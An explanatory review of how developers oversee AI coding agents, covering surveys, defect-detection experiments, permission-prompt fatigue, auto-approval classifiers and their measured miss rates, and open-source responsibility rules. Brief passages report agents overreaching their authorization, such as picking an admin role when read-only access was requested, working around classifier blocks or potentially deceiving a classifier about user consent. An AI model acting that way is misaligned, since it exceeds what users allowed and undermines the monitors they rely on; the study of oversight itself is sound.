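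Developers who check code carefully don't necessarily check their agents' actions carefully. Among the careful code reviewers, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a privileged command or reading a file of passwords, without looking closely. So did 67% of the other respondents, a difference that could be due to chance. Respondents who gave their agents more autonomy didn't use more safeguards.

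The 20% figure for logging matters because developers who never look at what the agent did have to rely on its own report of which tests it ran.

Wu and colleagues recruited participants through social media and a paid survey platform. They rejected 380 of 583 submissions, many because they came in implausibly fast. The percentages describe active users, about half of whom used agents daily, and can't be applied to developers in general.

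People who program for other reasons may check differently. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), a study of scientists who write code, 52.8% said they checked AI-generated code by running it to see whether it produced errors. Another 22.5% inspected the output and 19.4% read the code, but only 2.8% mentioned a test suite. The scientists used various kinds of AI coding assistants, so the results aren't specific to agents. A shop owner who checked this way might try one discount code at noon, see the lower price and find nothing wrong.

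### Where records and answers agree

Records and surveys agree most closely on who sets the standard for the work. Anthropic attributed about 70% of planning decisions, including what counts as done, to users. In the survey by Ververs and colleagues, 83% of respondents said people should decide what a task must achieve. The records describe what users did, while the survey describes what respondents think people should do, so the similar results don't come from measuring the same thing twice.

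People also step in for similar reasons in both sources, mainly to keep the work on course and less often to prevent damage. The most common reason among Wu and colleagues' respondents was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%). About half stepped in when it changed more than they had requested, and 34% did so because of a risky or destructive command. Corrections and missing context top Anthropic's list of reasons for interruptions.

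In the survey, 57% of respondents said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. This is compatible with interruption rates below 10%, because people can also respond after the agent finishes, as SWE-chat users did in nearly half of their prompts. But the records don't show whether people were watching, since someone who only looked at the result could also have sent a correction afterward.

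The two sets of records differ on how often the agent asks for clarification. In Anthropic's study, Claude Code asked more often than users interrupted it. In SWE-chat, it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues call the low figure surprising and don't explain it. The studies differ in their users, their dates and how they identified a question, and any of these could matter. Of the surveyed developers, 57% wanted the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous, such as the shop's request for codes that expire at "midnight".

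In the survey, 56% of respondents said they read the changed lines, but this is harder to verify because ordinary session logs don't record it. Qiao and colleagues' screen recordings are the closest test. The four developers who passed many tests and explained their work well spent only 1.5% of their time viewing source code, or about two minutes of a full-length session. They spent more time than the others checking the running application. The researchers timed review of the agent's proposed changes separately, so these developers may also have read code there. Still, the result suggests some effective users judge the work mainly by trying the application.

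### Has anyone followed the same check over time?

None of these studies tracks how often the same users ask for a particular check, such as "run the tests", as their agents improve. The studies therefore don't directly test whether users have stopped asking for checks because agents now run them unprompted.

Two laboratory studies allow a rough comparison. In early 2025, 16% of the Microsoft developers' prompts asked the agent to run tests. In March 2026, Qiao and colleagues' participants asked for a check in about 19% of prompts on average. The later figure includes checks of every kind, and the researchers had given those participants a test suite that they had to pass before moving on. Requests to run tests could therefore have fallen considerably even though the two percentages are similar.

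Baumann and colleagues found that the interruption rate stayed stable over the months they observed, whereas in Anthropic's data, it rose with users' experience. Both results can be true, because if new users keep joining, the average can stay level while individuals interrupt more with practice.

*Principal Trait Analysis* (Ikram, Du and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to following users over time. It covers 2,774 SWE-chat sessions from developers with at least two sessions each. A language model described how users behaved, sometimes with instructions to look for verification and oversight. The researchers grouped the descriptions into traits, such as giving the agent evidence of a failure, and a smaller model scored every session on each trait from 1 to 5. Average scores for the traits linked to success or failure stayed level or fell slightly over successive sessions.

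Users handing over some checks could explain the slight fall, but so could other causes. The traits are much broader than a request to run tests, and a developer's next session usually involves a different task. The scores are also unreliable. Two people rated a sample of student sessions from another dataset on the same scale, and the model's score exactly matched one person's only 26% of the time and the other's only 33%.

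SWE-chat contains most of what a better study would need. Researchers could pick developers with several months of logs, find every test run, note whether a prompt had asked for it, and compare the months before and after a change of model. The projects are public, so researchers could also account for any instruction files stored in them. They couldn't see instruction files in a developer's home folder, so some requested test runs would still look unprompted.

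## How well do people catch what the agent missed?

People often miss errors that the visible tests don't reveal, and they tend to be confident when they miss them. In an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), programmers fixed only 39% of the errors that researchers had planted in an agent's code, which passed its checks despite them. The researchers had earlier interviewed a separate group about when they stop checking.

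### When people say they check less

The 12 interviewees, eight students and four professionals, regularly used generative AI for programming, writing, learning or finding information. The researchers asked them to recall times they had accepted its output without evaluating it carefully.

Participants said they checked less when little was at stake, when they were short of time, and after the AI had done well repeatedly. One explained, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some deliberately checked less, while others noticed only afterwards that they had. One became more careful after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

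Interviewees could also stay busy without evaluating anything. They approved commands, tried a few functions, or asked the agent to fix something that didn't work. The session records in the previous section count prompts, corrections and interruptions, so they may include a lot of this activity.

Interviews can't show how often people miss errors, because nobody can recall an error they never discovered.

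### Thirty-six programmers and six tasks

The researchers planted the errors in the experiment, so they knew which ones each participant had missed. The 36 participants were aged 19 to 35 and used a coding agent to write six short Python functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. Their code also had to pass checks whose contents they couldn't see. In the instructions, the researchers warned them that these checks covered only basic functionality and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement or handled every edge case.

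Each participant received three kinds of code, twice each. One kind was correct. Another passed the checks but contained a silent defect. The third contained a visible defect, which made the checks fail, and came with a comment exposing the problem. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, then did three more.

Participants readily found the visible defects, which is unsurprising because they couldn't continue until the checks passed. They fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with a recorded outcome, and their success depended heavily on which defect it was.

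| What the function had to do | Silent defect | Participants who fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times in each room | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Drops members from any further class they attend | 3 of 12 |
| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 |
| Put a waiting list in order | Keeps a member's first listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 |
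| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 |
| Add up each member's charges | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 |

The 39% is therefore an average over six defects that the researchers chose, and another six could have given a very different figure. The hardest defect to find was an error at a boundary, where one class ends at the moment another begins. The online shop's discount codes have the same kind of boundary at midnight.

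Participants who rated themselves more skilled in Python fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 2 of 12, intermediate programmers fixed 39%, and advanced programmers fixed 8 of 14. The size of this gap is uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Errors could be easier or harder to find in ordinary work than in this experiment. A single short function is easier to read than a change spread across a large project, and participants wearing gaze-tracking glasses knew that researchers were observing them. On the other hand, the code was unfamiliar. A developer who had maintained the shop for years might know at once that refunds go through the function the agent has just changed. The experiment also covers only finished code. The next section describes a test of 1,053 people on a different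 task, approving dangerous commands.

### Feeling careful and being careful

Dissanayake and colleagues measured oversight in three ways. *Perceived oversight* is how confident participants felt about the solution and how thoroughly they thought they had checked it, each rated from 1 to 5. *Behavioral oversight* is what they visibly did, such as reading the code, returning to the requirements or running new inputs. *Effective oversight* is whether they fixed the defect.

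Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether the code was right. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix the silent defect. Learning their first-round results barely lowered their average confidence on silent-defect tasks, from 4.17 to 4.09.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. But they gave the ratings after the task, so finding a defect may have made them feel thorough.

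Tasks in which participants fixed the defect took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 minutes for the others. Some of the difference must be time spent on the repair. Participants also spent a larger share of the successful tasks without typing (62% versus 43%), possibly because they were reading or thinking. A harness that treated a pause in typing as inattention could therefore interrupt the people who were checking most carefully. Gaze and heart measurements didn't reliably separate successful tasks from unsuccessful ones.

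### Checks that could not find the error

In 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, participants did some checking beyond what the experiment required. Most failures to catch the defect came from checks that couldn't have exposed it.

| How the task ended | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Participant relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Participant made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
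| Participant tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Participant produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Participant recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Participant fixed the defect | 28 |

The function that added up charges shows how these checks differ. The agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work might not reveal this. Testing a cancelled charge, though sensible, wouldn't reveal it, because the code handled cancellations correctly. A $30 charge followed by a $30 refund would expose the defect, since the code would return $30 instead of zero, but the participant would still have to notice that $30 is wrong.

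In the second round, participants made additional checks about as often as before, but they fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. They improved most clearly at recognizing defects. In the first round, they misread evidence of a defect in 4 of the 15 tasks where they had produced it, compared with 1 of 20 in the second. Seeing their earlier results may have made them more suspicious, or they may have improved with practice. Every participant received the results, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

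A developer who reads the agent's tests instead of its code has less to read, but people also struggle to recognize a wrong test. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) studied 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers. Each saw short functions with AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error unless a stated condition is true. In a test, the assertion contains the expected answer.

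The programmers could assume that the function was correct and had to decide whether the assertion described it correctly. They recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is about chance. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Written explanations of the assertions didn't improve their accuracy overall, and explanations that left out part of the condition made them more confident than they were with no explanation.

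Experience didn't predict accuracy here, but it did among the 36 participants. The tasks differed, and the smaller study may have had too few beginners and advanced programmers to give a reliable result. Programming skill may also help more with finding a missing case than with judging a condition someone else has written.

### Does automation remove the practice that checking needs?

The concern that people get worse at supervising work they no longer do is much older than coding agents. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge drew on industrial plants and aircraft cockpits to argue that automating the easy parts of a job can make the remaining parts harder.

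In her account, designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Even motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working.

Taking over is difficult partly because skills decline without use, and people develop and retain working knowledge mainly by applying it. The operator also needs to know the plant's current state, and some manual operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has only been monitoring has less of this knowledge, yet must act when something has already gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

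Applied to programming, the argument contains two separate claims. One is that developers gradually lose the ability to judge code if agents write it for them. The other is that even a skilled developer understands a particular piece of code less well if an agent wrote it.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested the second claim with 54 computer science students. Each student had up to 50 minutes to build a variant of tic-tac-toe for the web. Some had an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. All the students then answered questions about their code without seeing the whole of it.

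The students with the agent finished the first task faster and more accurately, but they did worse on three of the four kinds of question.

| Question about the student's own code | Correct answers with the agent | Correct answers with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% |
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
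| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 74% | 75% |

Next, the students had 20 minutes to add colored symbols, a reset button and a new way to win. Everyone used only the limited chatbot for this, and the students who had started with the agent no longer had a significant advantage.

A statistical model by Balepur and colleagues suggests why. It divides the difference between the groups' scores on the second task, in percentage points, into three parts:

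17.7 (better code from the first task) − 20.4 (weaker comprehension) + 6.5 (everything else) = 3.8.

The total could plausibly be anywhere from 16 points in the chatbot group's favor to 24 in the agent group's. Comprehension also wasn't randomly assigned, so the model doesn't prove that weaker comprehension caused the loss of 20.4 points. But the result fits Bainbridge's argument that someone who has watched a machine do the work is less prepared to take over.

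The argument has weaker support when it comes to finding errors. Students with the agent predicted the effect of a change as well as the others, and that ability is probably more useful for catching a defect than remembering which snippet is theirs, but nobody asked them to find defects. The study also lasted only about two hours, so it can't show whether skills decline over months. One of the 12 interviewees did feel that relying on AI was making their coding skills rusty.

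Reviewing the agent's changes may preserve some understanding. The seven students who at least sometimes accepted edits file by file averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for the six who at least sometimes let edits through by sending another prompt. But the first group knew more about web programming beforehand, and still scored below the average for students who had used the chatbot.

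### When passing tests remove the warning

Bainbridge recommended that "automatic systems should fail obviously". She warned that an automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control.

An agent that tests its own work can have a similar effect. When it fixes crashes and failed tests before the developer sees them, the code improves, but the developer loses the signs that would have prompted them to investigate. The remaining errors pass the tests, sometimes because the tests share the code's mistakes, as Cuadron and Gupta found. One of the 36 participants described running the test cases and the required checks, "and when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct."

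Research on other kinds of automation gives some reason to expect this. In their review of studies on how people use and misuse automation, Parasuraman and Riley list its reliability and how noticeable its signals are among the factors that affect monitoring.

The experiment itself gives only limited evidence that a failure makes people look more closely. Participants fixed about 39% of silent defects that came before the visible defect in the same round and 40% of those after it. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that immediately followed the visible one, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the extra care fades quickly, but they treat the result as tentative because the second group had only six people.

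Fading alone wouldn't explain that result either. If participants had merely returned to their normal level of care, they should have fixed about 39% of the defects, not 9%. The correct task may have reassured them, or those six people may have been worse at finding defects from the start.

The visible defects were also cruder than the silent ones. In several tasks, for example, the visible defect was a function that returned nothing. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the difference in detection came from the failed check and how much from the cruder defect. To find out, researchers could give all participants the same defect and make the check fail for only half of them.

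People can check whether a test would warn them of a failure by causing that failure on purpose. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a woman without formal software training who used coding agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice. Several of her backup monitors checked intermediate steps but not whether a usable backup existed. One report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result, so missing checks were left out of the total. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she said. Her project therefore recreated particular failures to confirm that the tests detected them. The case doesn't show whether this reduced defects.

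The shop's developer could do the same by temporarily removing the expiry rule. The agent's test at 00:01 would then fail, which would show that it does test expiry. But the method finds gaps only for mistakes that someone has thought of. To learn that the tests miss the time zone mistake, the developer would have to deliberately make the code use the server's clock and see that both tests still pass.

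### Is it reasonable to skip the check?

People may sometimes be right not to look closely, because checking takes time and an error that would do little harm may not be worth finding. Several interviewees described making this judgment, and one participant in the experiment said they would check more in a high-stakes task but these "felt low stakes". Participants might have found more than 39% of the defects if they had been working on a real payment system.

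Some of the results fit this explanation. Participants fixed more defects after learning how their first solutions had performed, as people would if they adjusted their effort to the risk. Low stakes could also explain why so many settled for a quick, generic check.

Their confidence is harder to explain this way. Someone who knowingly skips a check should be less sure of the result, unless they believe the agent is almost always right. That belief can be reasonable in everyday work, but in this experiment average confidence hardly changed even after participants had seen their own results. Low stakes also don't easily explain why participants misread evidence they had made the effort to produce. Researchers could test the explanation directly by paying some participants for each defect they find, which neither this experiment nor the one on assertions did.

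The value of a check also depends on how likely it is to find the error. Suppose that 5% of an agent's submissions contain a silent defect, and that a closer look takes five minutes and exposes half of them. The developer would find one defect for every 40 looks, or 200 minutes of checking. That is a lot of time for spelling corrections, but it may be worthwhile for changes to prices and payments. Choosing a better check helps more than extra effort does. For example, one evening order from Los Angeles would be enough to expose the shop's expiry error.

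## What happens when software approves the agent's actions instead of the user?

Software can stop more dangerous commands than people do, at least when people are answering a long series of prompts. In an experiment that Anthropic paid for, 1,053 testers each saw one dangerous command, and 143 refused it. The classifier that replaces the user in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. But Anthropic sells Claude Code, and the classifier did much worse in a test by outside researchers. The classifier also checks only whether an action may go ahead, so it can approve every step of building a discount function that uses the wrong clock.

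### Why people stop reading permission prompts

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent asks the developer for permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. While adding discount codes to the online shop, it might ask to edit the checkout page, run a test, install a package and run the test again, waiting for an answer each time.

Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic infers that many people approve individual commands by reflex.

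The 97% approval rate doesn't prove this, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. An automated reviewer in OpenAI's Codex approves about 99% of the requests it receives, and fatigue can't explain that rate. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust, but an approval rate can't show which of these reasons applies.

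Plans are also easier to judge than commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts show only a raw command on one line, whereas plans and previews of changed lines give the user much more information. Users can also reject a plan because they'd prefer another approach. Claude Code labels this option "No, keep planning", so the 39% doesn't measure how often users found a plan dangerous.

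The ways people avoid the prompts are better evidence of fatigue. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses nearly all of them. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt had contained too little information, with some reports involving both.

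Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 agent users supports the same conclusion without relying on a seller's data. Of the respondents, 36% said they often approved the use of the internet or connected tools without close review, and 21% said the same about reading passwords and other sensitive files. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action this way, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, so heavier use alone doesn't appear to explain it.

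### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, a second language model acts as a classifier and decides whether an action may proceed. Anthropic's *Permission modes* sets out the order of decisions:

1. Claude Code compares the action with the user's rules, which can allow it, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode sets aside any "allow" rule so broad that it would let arbitrary code run.
2. If no rule applies, the agent may read files and edit those in its working folder without further review, with a few exceptions such as protected files.
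3. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, including most commands and network requests.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason. It then looks for a safer route or asks the user.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt.

In the shop, a rule might already allow the test command, and the edits to the checkout page would need no review. If the agent then tried to add the expiry field to the live database, the classifier should block it, because changes to production databases are on its default block list. The agent could make the change on a copy instead.

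After a refusal, the agent can keep working by looking for another route, but people don't always welcome this. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that a new attempt can feel like overreach if the user objected to the action's purpose, not just the method. Anthropic tells the agent not to work around a block, so the agent has to judge whether a different method is a safer path or a workaround.

When Claude Code sends an action to the classifier, it includes the user's messages, the project's instruction file and most of the agent's earlier actions. It leaves out the agent's explanations and the results of its commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that an agent might otherwise persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed.

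### From option to default

Anthropic first offered auto mode as an optional research preview on its Team plan, as it announced in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Outside researchers had tested it by early April 2026. On 14 August, Anthropic began making it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers and people using Claude through the API or a cloud provider still had to switch it on. Anthropic's study of how experienced users move to auto-approve predates the change in default.

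Later versions of Claude Code extended the auto mode default to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would get the same default on the Pro, Max and Team plans within a week. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked against the program on 12 November, also lists auto mode as the starting mode on every plan.

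Not every session starts in auto mode. Sessions started by a script (through the command "claude -p" or Anthropic's Agent SDK) begin in Manual mode, and Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for it in advance. Sessions also start in Manual at organizations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Users who had already chosen another mode keep it, and administrators can turn auto mode off.

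### How Codex's Auto-review differs

OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox, and a second agent reviews its requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times.

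The table draws on this account and on *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for the feature. In *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, OpenAI recommends starting with "Ask for approval" for most tasks.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Starting mode? | Yes, in most interactive sessions | No, the user must select it |
| What does it review? | Most commands and network requests that no rule settles | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
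| Does it see the agent's messages and command results? | No, in reviews that Claude Code requests itself | Yes, but not the agent's hidden reasoning |
| What happens after repeated denials? | Prompts return after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The turn stops after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
| Can the user override a denial? | Yes, for most blocks | Yes, for one retry, which the reviewer can deny again |

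Most of Codex's protection therefore depends on the sandbox. If the shop's developer gives the sandbox access to a folder with customer records, the reviewer won't check what the agent does there.

### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 people

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with the classifier's on the same commands.

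Anthropic reports totals of 800 commands that only the classifier stopped and six that only people stopped. The other numbers were calculated by subtraction.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the classifier and these people, 943 (89.6%) would have been stopped, compared with 13.6% for these people alone. The classifier alone would have stopped almost as many, 937 (89.0%), but adding these people would have brought back every approval prompt.

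People also helped least with the commands the classifier missed. They refused 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it allowed (6 of 116). If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would probably have caught about 16 of the 116. Perhaps some commands appeared harmless, so both people and the classifier missed them.

A person might still be a useful second check in some settings. The testers were answering a stream of mostly routine prompts, and they got worse as it went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Someone who sees only three prompts a day, each about a live database, might read them properly. But even early in a session, the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, so tiredness can't be the whole explanation.

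The unfamiliar environment may partly explain this. The testers had no customers or files of their own to lose and knew someone was evaluating them, so some may have reasonably assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. The shop's developer would probably hesitate longer over a command that deletes real orders. The experiment also planted only one command per person, so it can't show whether people become more careful after a mistake.

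The classifier's 89% is hard to interpret. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and if there were only a few, the result could depend heavily on which ones it chose. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Auto mode also did better in Anthropic's data from real sessions. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and if people switch to manual approval for risky work on live systems, those sessions would contain more serious harm even if both kinds of approval worked equally well.

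### False alarms and tests by outsiders

Anthropic's main figure for false alarms, from the launch of auto mode, is that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions that Claude Code had taken for the company's employees. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions would run into two false alarms, and after each one it would usually only have to try again.

The launch version of auto mode used a quick filter that leaned towards blocking, then a slower review of whatever the filter had flagged. The slower review cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic measured that 17% on only 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" and says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards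 for someone who reviews every action carefully.

The first independent evaluation found far more errors than Anthropic's figures show. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the risk wasn't. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far. Among the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70.3% of the excessive ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. The researchers attribute the difference to their deliberately ambiguous requests and don't claim that Anthropic's figures are wrong. They tested the version available in April, which Anthropic has since changed.

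A later comparison found milder results. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, ran agents on 682 development tasks that invited some kind of harm. Harm occurred in 14.8% of the tasks with auto mode and in 19.7% with no approval. On a second set of tasks, auto mode blocked the necessary command in 3.9% of the harmless cases. The researchers used a Chinese model as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier, so they did not test auto mode exactly as Anthropic sells it. The agent without approval also ran in a different harness, which could account for some of the difference in harm.

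The companies' own accounts and the outside tests together show that automated reviewers can misjudge what the user has authorized, or miss harm that isn't apparent from the action they are judging. Wu, Chen and colleagues built a reviewer that runs each command in an isolated environment, checks what changed, and then keeps or reverses the result. When it replaced the built-in classifier in Claude Code, the share of tasks with harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%.

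Anthropic also commissioned tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to take over the agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. This is little evidence about auto mode itself, since only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the approval step switched off. Auto-review had more attacks to stop, since 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol without it.

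In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a post about Anthropic's article, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands in the experiment, and wants more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results.

### An approved action can still produce wrong code

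The classifier checks whether an action is safe and whether the user has authorized it. In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode caught the mismatch. Qu and colleagues describe such overreach as a problem of authorization rather than capability, because the command might have worked.

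The classifier's approval doesn't show that the code is correct. An agent in auto mode can write an expiry function that wrongly uses the server's clock, add two tests that make the same mistake and run them without doing anything the classifier should block. Auto mode may make such a mistake more likely, because it encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. Unless the request tells Claude to ask, it may never ask the developer which midnight ends the offer.

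For the code itself, OpenAI has trained a separate reviewer that can search the whole project and run programs to look for faults. Claude Code's classifier still protects some checks on code by blocking the agent, by default, from approving its own pull request, merging one that no person has approved, or switching off the tests that a server runs.

Users can also still make decisions themselves. They can return to Manual mode at any time, approve most blocked actions, or write rules that always forbid an action or always require an approval prompt. Anthropic lets an organization list the code repositories and services that the classifier should trust, so that it stops blocking routine internal work.

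A user can state a limit in the conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier treats it as a reason to block. But the limit can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a rule for any limit that must stay in force. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The shop's developer could leave routine commands to auto mode and require a prompt for commands that change the live database or email customers. Adding discount codes might then produce two prompts instead of 50, and the developer would have more reason to read them.

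## Who is responsible for code that the agent checked itself?

Three major open-source projects, the Linux kernel, LLVM and Debian, hold the person who submits a change responsible for it, even if an agent wrote and tested every line. These rules make clear whom to ask when something breaks, but the submitter may still lack the time or skill to find the error beforehand. Two other views of responsibility start from this problem. One is that agents and the companies that make them should supply evidence that users can judge. The other is that responsibility moves to whoever defines the requirements and the checks.

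### The acceptance view: whoever submits the code answers for it

The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* bars agents from adding a "Signed-off-by" line to a change. Contributors use that line to certify that they have the right to submit the code, and only humans can legally certify this. The human contributor must also review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*, the rule grew out of a 2025 summit where the kernel's maintainers, who decide which changes enter the project, treated human accountability as non-negotiable.

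When the agent looks for bugs, it must try to reproduce any that aren't trivial, test its fix, and state what it couldn't build or test. It must never send anything itself. The agent can do much of the checking, but a person is responsible for the result.

The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* require contributors to understand everything they submit and be able to defend it. LLVM, which develops compiler components, treats the contributor as the author of the whole change and requires contributors to read all generated code before asking anyone else to review it.

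In August 2026, Debian, which publishes an operating system, held a vote among its developers on eight proposals about AI. The winning text of the *General Resolution* (2026) places responsibility for every contribution on the person who submits it. It beat a proposal to ban AI-assisted contributions by 287 votes to 115. Five of the eight proposals explicitly made contributors responsible, including two that urged them to avoid AI.

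Many other projects are less explicit. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) classified 281 policies, mostly from the most popular projects on GitHub. Of these, 83.3% permit or encourage AI-assisted code and 67.3% require a high level of human involvement, such as review or testing, but only 43.4% assign accountability to the human contributor.

The best argument for the acceptance view is that contributors who have to answer for their code have a reason to check it before maintainers review it. A contributor can now produce a long change in minutes, while a maintainer may need hours to review it. LLVM calls a contribution "extractive" if reviewing and merging it takes more from the project than it adds. *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (Carter, 2026) describes a survey in which 64% of maintainers from large projects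 reported that AI-assisted contributions had lengthened reviews.

The rule also means that someone can explain the code and repair it later. Armin Ronacher, one of the early adopters Ververs and colleagues studied, says that AI doesn't own the code and that he is responsible for how it runs in production.

But these projects wrote their rules mainly to govern contributors, so the rules don't determine what a shop owes its customers. The rules also depend on people reviewing the code. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* (2026) points out that Debian relies entirely on human review, one of the first steps that teams drop as the volume of code grows. A maintainer who sees only the changed lines can't tell whether the contributor has read them.

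### The evidence view: agents and their makers should show their work

Wang and colleagues argue that coding systems should actively support oversight instead of leaving it entirely to users. They are writing about research and design, and they don't propose making companies liable for faulty code.

They start from the premise that users can't trust what they can't verify. Tests that the agent wrote don't solve this problem, because the user has to check them too. Long changes are harder to check, and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source projects, agents' successful fixes were consistently longer than the reference fixes.

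Wang and colleagues therefore want the evidence to suit the task and the user. The agent might briefly summarize the main steps of a data-processing program, including how it handled missing values, or show a preview of a web page. They leave open how to measure the quality of such evidence, and how much of it people can take in before their judgment suffers.

Another argument for holding AI companies partly responsible is that they have more control over the models. *You Can't Open an LLM With a Screwdriver* (2026), which reports an expert panel's discussion, notes that users rent models they can't inspect or repair, while a handful of companies have most of the ability to evaluate them. If only users are responsible for errors, the companies best able to prevent those errors have less reason to do so.

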